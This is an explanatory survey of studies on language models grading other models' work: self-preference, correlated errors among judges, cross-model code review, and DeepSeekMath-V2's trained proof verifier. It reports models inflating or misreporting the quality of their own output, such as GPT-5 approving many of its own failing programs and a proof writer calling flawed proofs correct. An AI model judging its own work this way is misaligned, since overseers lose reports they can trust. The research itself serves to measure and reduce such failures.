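In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that models could recognize their own summaries of news articles and tended to prefer them, and that the two tendencies were correlated. But a model that writes the best summaries ought to prefer its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that the early experiments didn't check whose answers were better.

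Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, dealt with this by using "gold judgments", the combined verdicts of three outside models, as a stand-in for the truth. Their measure is the DBG score:

DBG score = how often the grader prefers its own answer − how often the gold judges prefer it

The results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B show why the subtraction matters. Qwen preferred its own answers to those of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time. The gold judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, even though a comparison with Llama's judgments alone would suggest that it favored them.

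The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the version with 14 billion. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased. But a poor grader can get a high DBG score without favoring itself. A grader that guesses will choose its own answer half the time, so its DBG score will be 50 points minus the percentage of comparisons in which its answer really is better. The smallest model's opponent was Llama 3.1 70B, which it would rarely beat. If its answers were better 8.3% of the time, guessing alone would produce a score of 41.7 points.

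Roytburg and colleagues found a way to tell guessing from bias. They took comparisons in which the grader's own answer was wrong or worse, replaced that answer with another model's wrong or worse answer to the same question, and measured how much less likely the grader was to vote for it. Using Chen and colleagues' data, they found that the smallest Qwen2.5 model voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 49.8%. It voted for other models' inferior answers with almost the same probability, so it was evidently guessing.

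The larger versions were better graders but favored themselves more. The version with 32 billion weights voted for its own inferior answers with a probability of only 22.3%, but that was 11.9 points higher than when the inferior answer came from another model. The difference was 4.9 points for the version with 7 billion weights and 9.2 for the one with 14 billion. Bias therefore grew with size under this test, whereas it appeared to shrink when measured by DBG scores. Some of the growth may still reflect the quality of the answers, because a large model's wrong answers may be more convincing than the ones that replaced them. When Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to four earlier studies, about half of the biases remained statistically significant.

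Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people's scores as the independent standard. Trained annotators rated 5,364 answers by nine models, and the same nine models graded them. A regression then split each grader's scores into parts:

grader's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + self-bonus

Leniency is how generous the grader is to everyone, and sensitivity is how closely its scores follow people's. The self-bonus applies only to the grader's own answers. The full version has a similar bonus for answers from other models by the same developer. Suppose a grader has a leniency of zero, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self-bonus of 0.25. If people give 0.5 to both its answer and another model's, the grader will give the other model's answer 0.4 and its own 0.65.

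The real bonuses were much smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers by an amount comparable to a 0.02 difference between two models' scores. But average scores mostly fell between 0.9 and 1, so even a bonus that small could reverse the ranking of models with similar scores. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored itself too low. The method depends on accurate human scores, because it would count any real merit the annotators missed as bias. The results were similar, though, when other models' scores replaced the human ones.

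Yang and colleagues found even larger differences between models. They used only pairs of answers that two outside models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. For each grader, they measured how often it chose its own answer whichever came first, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer in similar pairs that didn't include its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favored their own answers and nine significantly favored other models' answers.

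### When the grader's own answer is wrong

Self-preference does the most harm when it leads a grader to approve a wrong answer. Pombal and colleagues measured this on programming problems, where software can check whether an answer is right. Twelve models wrote code, which the researchers ran against 5,685 tests. Each model then judged, test by test, whether its own and the others' code would pass. The table shows how often seven of the graders marked a test as passed when the code had failed it. The ratios compare this rate with the rate for unrelated models' code.

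| Grader | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio for own code | Ratio for the same developer's other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
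| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve graders, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it passed 128 of the 337 test failures in its own code. Those failures were so few that this leniency hardly affected its overall accuracy. Anyone who chose a grader by overall accuracy would therefore choose GPT-5 and not notice the leniency.

To check whether a strong model's mistakes are just harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as Claude's, so the difficulty of the tests can't explain the whole gap.

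GPT-5 may miss errors in its own code because it misunderstands the problem in the same way when writing and when grading. Claude's code can fail the same test for a different reason, one that GPT-5 can detect. The results for gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, fit this explanation. It was more lenient toward GPT-5's failures than toward its own, which is odd if it was favoring itself but makes sense if the two models misunderstand the same problems.

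Pombal and colleagues also tested instructions that are hard to misunderstand, such as using no commas. Only two of the twelve graders showed statistically clear self-preference, but the strongest models broke so few of these instructions that the test could easily have missed a bias.

How a model grades its own answers on one task may not predict how it grades them on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 undervalued its own answers in Yang and colleagues' comparisons, which mostly used open-ended requests, but it was too lenient toward its own failed code.

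### Familiarity, recognition and length

One proposed cause of self-preference is familiarity. Models tend to give higher scores to text they find predictable, and they usually find their own text predictable. To test this, Pombal and colleagues took the quarter of outputs that each grader found most predictable and compared its verdicts on its own and other models' work. They could do this for nine models with public weights. These graders were still 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failed code as other models', so familiarity doesn't fully explain the bias on code. The ratio was only 1.03 on the medical rubrics, and no clear bias remained on the simple instructions.

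Chen and colleagues had a model rewrite both answers in the same style before grading. This cut the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 points to 7.2. Rewriting makes a model's text both less familiar to the model and harder for it to recognize, so either effect could explain the drop.

Pombal and colleagues asked the same nine graders which outputs were their own, and the results seem at first to be stronger evidence for recognition. Graders were 1.88 times as likely to pass their own failed code as unrelated models' failed code when they said it was theirs, and 0.72 times as likely when they didn't.

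But models often identify a text as their own because they rate it highly. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) showed models two texts and asked which was their own or, in a separate test, which was better. How often a model preferred its own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it recognized that text, depending on the kind of text. A grader that mistakes faulty code for good code may therefore both pass the code and identify it as its own, without recognition affecting the verdict.

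Most models can recognize their own text at better than chance, even when the other text came from a model with an equal public rating. St. Amand and colleagues also trained three models to identify their own text and then had them rank answers from several models. In the condition with the largest effect, gpt-oss-20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before and Qwen3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly ranked its own lower. When they trained gpt-oss-20B to identify Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher.

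So recognition can cause preference, at least after training, but it is less clear how much it contributes in ordinary graders. The effect was largest when the training questions most resembled the grading task, so the models may partly have learned to pick a certain kind of text regardless of the question. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that telling graders who had written each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%, although one would expect an increase. Labels raised scores slightly in the experiments on identical text, but hiding who wrote each answer evidently offers little protection against self-preference.

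Length seems to make the bias worse without being its main cause. On code, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a grader's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. It rose only slightly with length on the medical rubrics and showed no steady trend on the simple instructions. Long programs are harder to check, so any misunderstanding would be more likely to affect the verdict. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues accounted for length, their estimates of self-preference hardly changed.

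### Models from the same developer

A company might try to avoid self-preference by having a different model from the same developer grade the answers. This probably would not help much with code, because every grader in the table that clearly favored its own code also favored code from the same developer's other models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude models favored other models in their own families, but found no such preference among Llama or Mistral models.

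Other studies have found little or no favoritism toward models from the same family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) detected none in Llama, Qwen or Sarvam models, and *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern among its graders. Both were checking whether favoritism had distorted their own results, and may have missed small effects. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports that graders favor their own family about as strongly as they favor themselves, but its calculation for families includes each grader's verdict on its own answer, so it can't show whether other models in the family benefit too.

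### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to keep a model from grading its own answers, which requires another grader that is good enough. A panel of graders can also help. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five graders from different developers. The panel was 4.2 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failed code as unrelated models' failed code, compared with 20.2 times for GPT-5 alone, even though GPT-5 had one of the five votes. But using the panel means paying for five verdicts instead of one, and it can still be wrong when its members make the same mistake.

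Yang and colleagues had graders choose between two answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), then used the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, but took more computation. The average is high largely because LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%; the other three models' bias fell by about 19% on average. Asking graders to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Pombal and colleagues also found no benefit from more reasoning. In their tests, rubrics produced much less self-preference than choosing between two answers, but not clearly less than giving each answer a score.

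Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating a grader's self-bonus and subtracting it from its scores. This requires independent scores, usually from people, for at least a sample of the answers. The subtraction can correct a ranking, because a ranking depends on averages. It is much less useful for deciding whether to release one particular program, because knowing that GPT-5 passes 38% of its own failures doesn't show whether this program is one of them.

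## A fresh session or a different model as the reviewer

A programmer who doesn't trust a model's review of code it wrote can have the same model review the code in a new session, or give the code to a different model. The different model has its own blind spots, though, and may be worse at programming.

### The same model in a new session

Khullar and colleagues found that a model judges its own patches less leniently in a new session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a new session also helps a model find errors. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, the model then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays.

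The same model reviewed the altered work either in the conversation where it had written the original or in a new session that contained only the work. Song scored the reviews on precision, the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall, the share of planted errors that the review found. A measure called F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

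A review that lists ten problems, including two of the five planted errors, has a precision of 20%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of about 27%.

The new session averaged an F1 of 28.6% and the original conversation 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The new session found slightly fewer of the planted errors but raised fewer other complaints. A second review in the original conversation did significantly worse than the new session, with an F1 of 21.7%. But Song's script for that second review included an instruction to focus on parts the model had not mentioned before, so the model may have left out errors it had already reported.

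Song originally claimed a clear advantage for the new session, but withdrew most of that claim after checking the records. In one of the three runs of the original-conversation review, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced those findings, and excluded the run. With that run included, the new session's advantage would have been statistically significant. The new session also had the highest score in only one of its three runs.

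The study has other weaknesses. It has one author and tests one model, and the remaining records don't include the model's raw output. Most of the new-session reviews were in English, but the software that checked whether they had found the planted errors used Korean descriptions of those errors, so it may have missed some correct findings.

Song's result doesn't contradict Khullar and colleagues', because a new session may make a model less lenient about flaws it recognizes without helping it find more of them. Song's design also gave the model little reason to be lenient, since the errors were planted and not its own, and the script pasted the altered work into the user's turn even in the original conversation.

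### Adding a second model

A follow-up paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), gave the same 30 pieces of work to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.3%, not significantly better than Claude's 28.6% in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% when it saw the original request and 27.0% when it didn't, so using a different model was no advantage in itself.

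Combining reviews from Claude and GPT-5.4 caught more errors than combining two reviews from Claude. In the first run, Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85, or 56.7%. Claude found only 64, or 42.7%, across two new-session reviews. The 14-point difference is statistically significant.

But GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, as many as Claude found in two attempts. A fairer comparison is between the mixed pair and two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces of work where no session failed, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed pair's benefit may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one, and Song says the data can't separate the two explanations.

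The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Claude missed 62.7% of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 36% of the errors, and the pair would have found 64% instead of 56.7%. Pairs of radiologists also find less than they would if their misses were independent.

An outside model can be free of the original model's bad habits but also lack useful knowledge. Song's software attributed 9.4% of the outside reviewers' false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge. Most of these wrongly reported that a feature or tool associated with Claude did not exist. Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on programs (40.7% against 37.2%), but every outside reviewer scored higher than Claude on the tutorials. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

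The 56.7% is also among the best results from the available runs. Other pairings of Claude with GPT-5.4 found as few as 44.7% of the errors, and other pairs of Claude reviews found as few as 30.0%. Song excluded 14 failed sessions by the outside models and did not check by hand whether the software had matched findings to errors correctly. When Song repeated the comparison on another team's published data from older models, the mixed pair found only half a percentage point more of the errors than two same-model reviews, a difference that could also be due to chance.

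### Claude and Codex review each other's programs

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether review makes programs more likely to work, using 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent) each wrote a program for every problem. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's.

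The reviewer received the problem and the draft but not the writer's reasoning, so even a model reviewing its own draft did so in a fresh session. The researchers instructed the reviewer to look for bugs, missed special cases and inefficiencies without running the code, and then to return a finished program, either the original or an improved version. They ran the hidden tests on both the drafts and the reviewed programs.

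| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Fixed by review | Broken by review | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Codex | 83 (71.6%) | 21 | 6 | 98 (84.5%) |
| Codex | Claude | 83 (71.6%) | 26 | 5 | 104 (89.7%) |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | 106 (91.4%) |
| Claude | Codex | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 13 | 96 (82.8%) |

When Codex reviewed its own work, it repaired 21 of its 33 failing programs, which shows that many of its failures did not come from a lack of knowledge. At least one repair in the experiment changed only the format: Claude removed surrounding marks that had kept the testing software from reading a program by Codex.

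Codex made Claude's work worse, even though rules for people would recommend an independent reviewer like Codex. This was partly because most of Claude's programs already worked, so Codex had more chances to break a program than to fix one. But Codex also did worse with Claude's programs than with its own. It broke 12% of Claude's working programs and 7% of its own, and it fixed only 30% of Claude's failing programs compared with 64% of its own. At the rates for its own programs, it would have broken about eight of Claude's and fixed about six, a net loss of one or two programs rather than ten. These percentages are rough because Claude had only ten failing programs.

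In one case, Codex replaced a correct method for finding a running median with a different one that failed the tests. Xiang and colleagues think Codex tended to start again when unsure, while Claude tended to repair one part and leave the rest alone. They based this on a few examples and did not count rewrites. The instructions may have encouraged rewriting, because they covered inefficiencies as well as errors and required a complete program every time. If Codex had only been able to leave comments, a person or Claude could have ignored the bad ones.

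When Codex was the writer, Claude's review raised the pass rate to 89.7% and Codex's own review raised it to 84.5%. This is weak evidence for using a different model, because the difference is only six programs and Claude was the better programmer to begin with. Claude could have made the same improvement by solving the problems itself. Working alone, it passed more tests than Codex with Claude as its reviewer, and it cost about half as much, $0.23 per problem compared with $0.44. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of who reviews whom from the difference in ability. Two equally capable models would make a better test.

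The experiment also measured only whether review improved a draft. Neither model had to approve or reject anything, so the results don't show how many faulty programs Codex would have approved, or whether Claude would have approved fewer.

### Independence or ability?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied approval directly, with many more models. They measured the benefit of using only the answers a reviewer approves:

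gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of the answers the reviewer approves are right, keeping only the approved answers raises accuracy by 15 percentage points. When the model is its own reviewer, this gain is one way to measure the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model's output improves when its own judgments are used to select among its answers.

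Across 21 models and nine tests, the gain from review was smallest when a model reviewed its own answers, somewhat larger for answers from related models, and largest for answers from unrelated models. More capable models were more likely to approve their own wrong answers, and slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from unrelated models.

Lu and colleagues suggest that self-review adds little for newer models because they already recheck their work while answering. The researchers found phrases like "let me check" in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of answers by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of answers by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

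Differences in ability could also explain part of the result. A strong model's own answers are mostly right, so keeping only the ones it approves can't raise the share of correct answers by much. Weaker models' answers leave more room for improvement. The gain would then be larger when the model reviews unrelated models, even if it were just as good at catching its own mistakes as theirs.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) deals with this problem better. Six models answered questions about medical images, then each judged all the wrong answers without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each reviewer was overall and how convincing each writer's errors were to all reviewers. Using a different model therefore does seem to help for reasons other than ability.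 The models may have misread the images in the same way twice, or preferred their own style of answer.

In *PROVE* (2026), another study of medical images, using a different model as the checker appeared to help a lot, but much of the gain came from that model's greater ability. The method for detecting wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.726 when models checked their own answers and 0.821 when a different model did. The different model was always GPT-5.4, the best checker in the study. GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.65 on theirs, so most of them would have gained a lot from any checker as good as GPT-5.4. Still, every model was worst at checking its own answers, which agrees with *Verification Mirage*.

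### When different models make the same mistake

A different model helps more as a reviewer when its errors differ more from those of the model it reviews. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would have picked the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so about 60% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

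Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the study will count it as a shared error. Accurate models make few real errors, so a faulty key would affect their figures the most. Mistakes in the key can't easily explain the agreement among weaker models, which make too many errors for the key to account for.

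Kim and colleagues also showed how shared errors distort grading. They used a strong model's answers as the answer key and marked other models' answers right when they matched. This made weaker models look more accurate, especially those from the same company as the grader, because they got credit for making the same mistakes. Stronger models looked less accurate because they lost credit for correct answers to questions the grader got wrong. A grader can therefore favor a different model that shares its errors, even if it has no preference for its own work.

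Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers will both accept a false claim. Let p be the share of false claims that one reviewer accepts, q the share that the other accepts, and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated:

false agreement = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

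Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, only 0.5% of false claims will get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, the second part of the formula adds about 2 points, so 2.5% will get past both, five times as many. In the worst case, the first model accepts every false claim that the second does, and 5% will get past both.

The formula also shows why choosing a reviewer for its independence alone can be a mistake. If the model that accepts 5% of false claims is replaced with one that accepts 10%, false agreement rises from 2.5% to 2.8%, even though the new model's errors are less correlated with the first model's (0.2 instead of 0.3).

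Gorbett and colleagues found little practical benefit in pairing models from different families. They studied 15 models with public weights and used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

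They also looked at the models' yes-or-no answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. On three sets of claims about short texts, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. On simple factual statements, the figure was below 3%. The models had to answer at once, without reasoning, so the error rates may be lower when a current model reviews carefully.

The study includes a way to catch some shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. Two models are asked whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, because the statements contradict each other. But if both get the pair backward, their answers are consistent and look the same as correct ones. On the three harder sets, the check could prove that at least 2% to 11% of the statements both models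 accepted were false, well below the true share.

### What a unanimous panel is worth

Approval by several models looks like much stronger evidence than approval by one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. They judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. To estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information, Kohli used a standard formula for n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

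effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Some of the panel's errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many that people disagreed on. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

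On every test, the best single judge matched or beat the panel. Panels can still be useful, because identifying the best judge requires knowing the right answers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), however, which used model judges to check product information for online shops, a panel beat each of its members. Its 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes because their errors were correlated. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from another family helped more than adding another version of the same model.

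Stronger models may make less independent panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) found that ten judges built from five small models were worth about 3.5 independent votes. It then tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right about 92% of the time when choosing the better of two answers, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times its usual rate. The three together were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Their errors were about as closely correlated as those of three Gemini models from Google, so choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independence.

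The errors of strong and small models had a correlation of only 0.07. A panel's number of effective votes measures how much its judges' errors overlap, and adding the five small models to a panel of six strong ones doubled that number from 1.9 to 3.8. Accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the panel of GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time with fewer effective votes. A panel of poor judges can have many effective votes if their errors overlap little.

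Counting votes as independent can also lead people to the wrong conclusion about which system is better. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, ten judges compared two sets of answers to 100 questions. One set was significantly better in a statistical test that counted the votes as 1,000 separate data points, but the difference could have been chance when the test counted only the 100 questions. The two tests disagreed in this way in up to 28% of the comparisons.

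A reviewer with a different design may still make the same errors as the model it reviews. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. On the errors Jev was most confident about, three ordinary language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. The study counted departures from human ratings as errors, and most of the models were stricter than the human raters on most of the graded scales, so some shared "errors" may only reflect a different convention for using the scale. These would still matter to someone relying on a second model to catch the first one's departures from human judgment.

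Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the overlap on a small set of examples with trusted answers before relying on a panel. About 100 examples were enough for their methods. A software company can get such examples by running tests on old patches, but they are much harder to get for work that no test can check.

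## DeepSeekMath-V2: a model trained to check its own proofs

A mathematical proof written in ordinary language is also hard to check by running a test. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model it trained to write such proofs and to find faults in them. The approach relies on the generation-verification gap, which exists only for some tasks.

### When checking is easier than producing

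Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as the improvement that comes from weighting a model's answers by a checker's scores:

gap(f, g) = J(f weighted by g's scores) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is the average quality of the answers, such as the share that are correct. The self-review gain that Lu and colleagues measured is a simple version in which f and g are the same model and only the answers it approves count.

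Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets four answers right. It then approves five of the answers, three of which are right. Keeping only the approved answers raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Song and colleagues' definition applies the weighting to each question separately, so a model can't score well by approving only its answers to easy questions.

Because strong models have little left to gain, the researchers also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. In the example, the model gained 20 of a possible 60 points, so the relative gap is a third.

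Checking an answer is easier than producing one when the rules for a right answer are simple but finding one takes a long search, as in the logic puzzles that Claude Haiku 4.5 rechecked well. Song and colleagues tested models on small sudokus, where every row, column and two-by-two block of a four-by-four grid must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B got 8.8% of its attempts right, and keeping only the answers it approved raised this to 25.8%. Three smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that these models could not reason well enough to apply even simple rules, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

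### Checking facts

The same researchers expected no gap on trivia, because a model that never learned a fact has nothing to check its answer against. On 3,610 trivia questions, the Qwen2 models gained less than one point from their own verdicts, even the largest, which answered 41% correctly.

More recent work qualifies this. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to judge a proposed answer before they could produce the answer, much as a person may recognize a name she can't recall. More training usually closed this gap, because the models became good at both. Training on unrelated facts reopened it, because their ability to produce the answers faded faster than their ability to recognize them.

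Commercial models showed a similar pattern on real facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced the right score for basketball games from around 2013 only half the time, but when shown a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Models could both recall and check recent stock prices, which many sources report. For the most obscure facts, such as old lottery numbers, they could often do neither. Checking also worked badly for facts that had changed. The small models, after being retrained with a new answer, gave that answer but still accepted the old one.

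These results conflict less with the trivia result than they seem to. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mostly had models judge wrong answers that the researchers had picked. A model's own wrong answer is one it assigned a fairly high probability, so it is probably harder for the model to reject. Consistent with this, models in an experiment with weekly pop charts were worse at rejecting a wrong song if it had held the same chart position in a nearby week. GPT-5.4 might therefore catch far fewer than 88% of its own wrong scores.

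### Training a checker on experts' scores

Developers usually train models in mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that this fails for proofs because many have no final answer to check, and because a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. DeepSeek therefore needed a way to grade the argument itself.

The team collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scored 0.

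Next the team trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. They used reinforcement learning, in which software calculates a reward for each output and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The main part of the reward was:

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

If the experts gave a proof 0 and the verifier gave it 0.5, the verifier earned 0.5.

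This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier could earn full marks for correctly scoring a flawed proof even if the faults it listed were not real. To fix this, experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team used those grades to train a second checker, the meta-verifier. It judges whether the faults the verifier lists are real and whether they justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so listing faults that weren't there reduced the reward.

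The meta-verifier's average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But training had rewarded the verifier for high grades from the meta-verifier, so some of the increase may come from learning what the meta-verifier grades highly rather than from inventing fewer faults.

### Rewarding the writer for admitting flaws

The team then trained a third model, the writer, to produce proofs that the verifier would score highly. The writer could improve a proof when given the flaws the verifier had found. But when it wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

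The writer may well have been able to find those flaws, because the team had started its training from a copy of the verifier. If so, its failure was more like that of the people who accepted their own bad arguments than like a shared blind spot. But learning to write proofs may have weakened the model's ability to check them.

DeepSeek's solution was to reward the self-assessment too. The writer produced a proof, followed by an analysis and a score of its own. The verifier scored the proof, and the analysis got a grade of the kind the meta-verifier gives. For any response in the required format:

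reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × analysis grade

Suppose the verifier gives a proof a score of 0. If the writer also gives it 0 and explains the flaw well enough to earn an analysis grade of 1, the writer's reward is 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If the writer gives the proof a perfect score of 1, that score is off by 1, so the second term is also 0 and the reward is 0.

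The table gives the reward in these and other cases, assuming an analysis grade of 1. A writer that overlooked a flaw would probably get a lower grade, so the 0.50 in the fourth row is a maximum.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fatally flawed) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 (fatally flawed) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 1 | 0.50 |
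| 1 (complete) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 (complete) | 0 | 0.76 |

When the verifier can detect a flaw, admitting it always earns a higher reward than hiding it. The weights also give a good proof at least three times the reward of a bad proof whose flaws are accurately admitted. The proof-writing model therefore does best by finding and fixing flaws before it finishes.

The reward doesn't make the writer cautious, though. Suppose its proof has a 60% chance of being complete and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed. For the self-assessment, calling the proof perfect earns 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 on average, while calling it fatally flawed earns 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096. The writer does best to call the proof perfect, so its approval may mean only that the proof is more likely right than wrong. That is useful for deciding whether to keep working, but it's a low standard for certifying a proof.

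### Where the loop closes

Experts contribute to this process by scoring proofs and grading the verifier's analyses, but the writer's rewards come from models. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, the writer earns up to 1.00 for calling the proof perfect and only 0.76 for correctly calling it fatally flawed. Training would then teach the writer to miss the same kinds of flaws as the verifier.

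The team repeated the whole process several times. As the writer improved, its proofs became harder to check, and the verifier needed new examples with reliable scores. At first, experts scored these with the help of the verifier's analyses. Later the team automated the scoring:

1. The verifier analyzes each proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses it several times, and a majority vote decides whether it is valid.
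3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof gets a 1.
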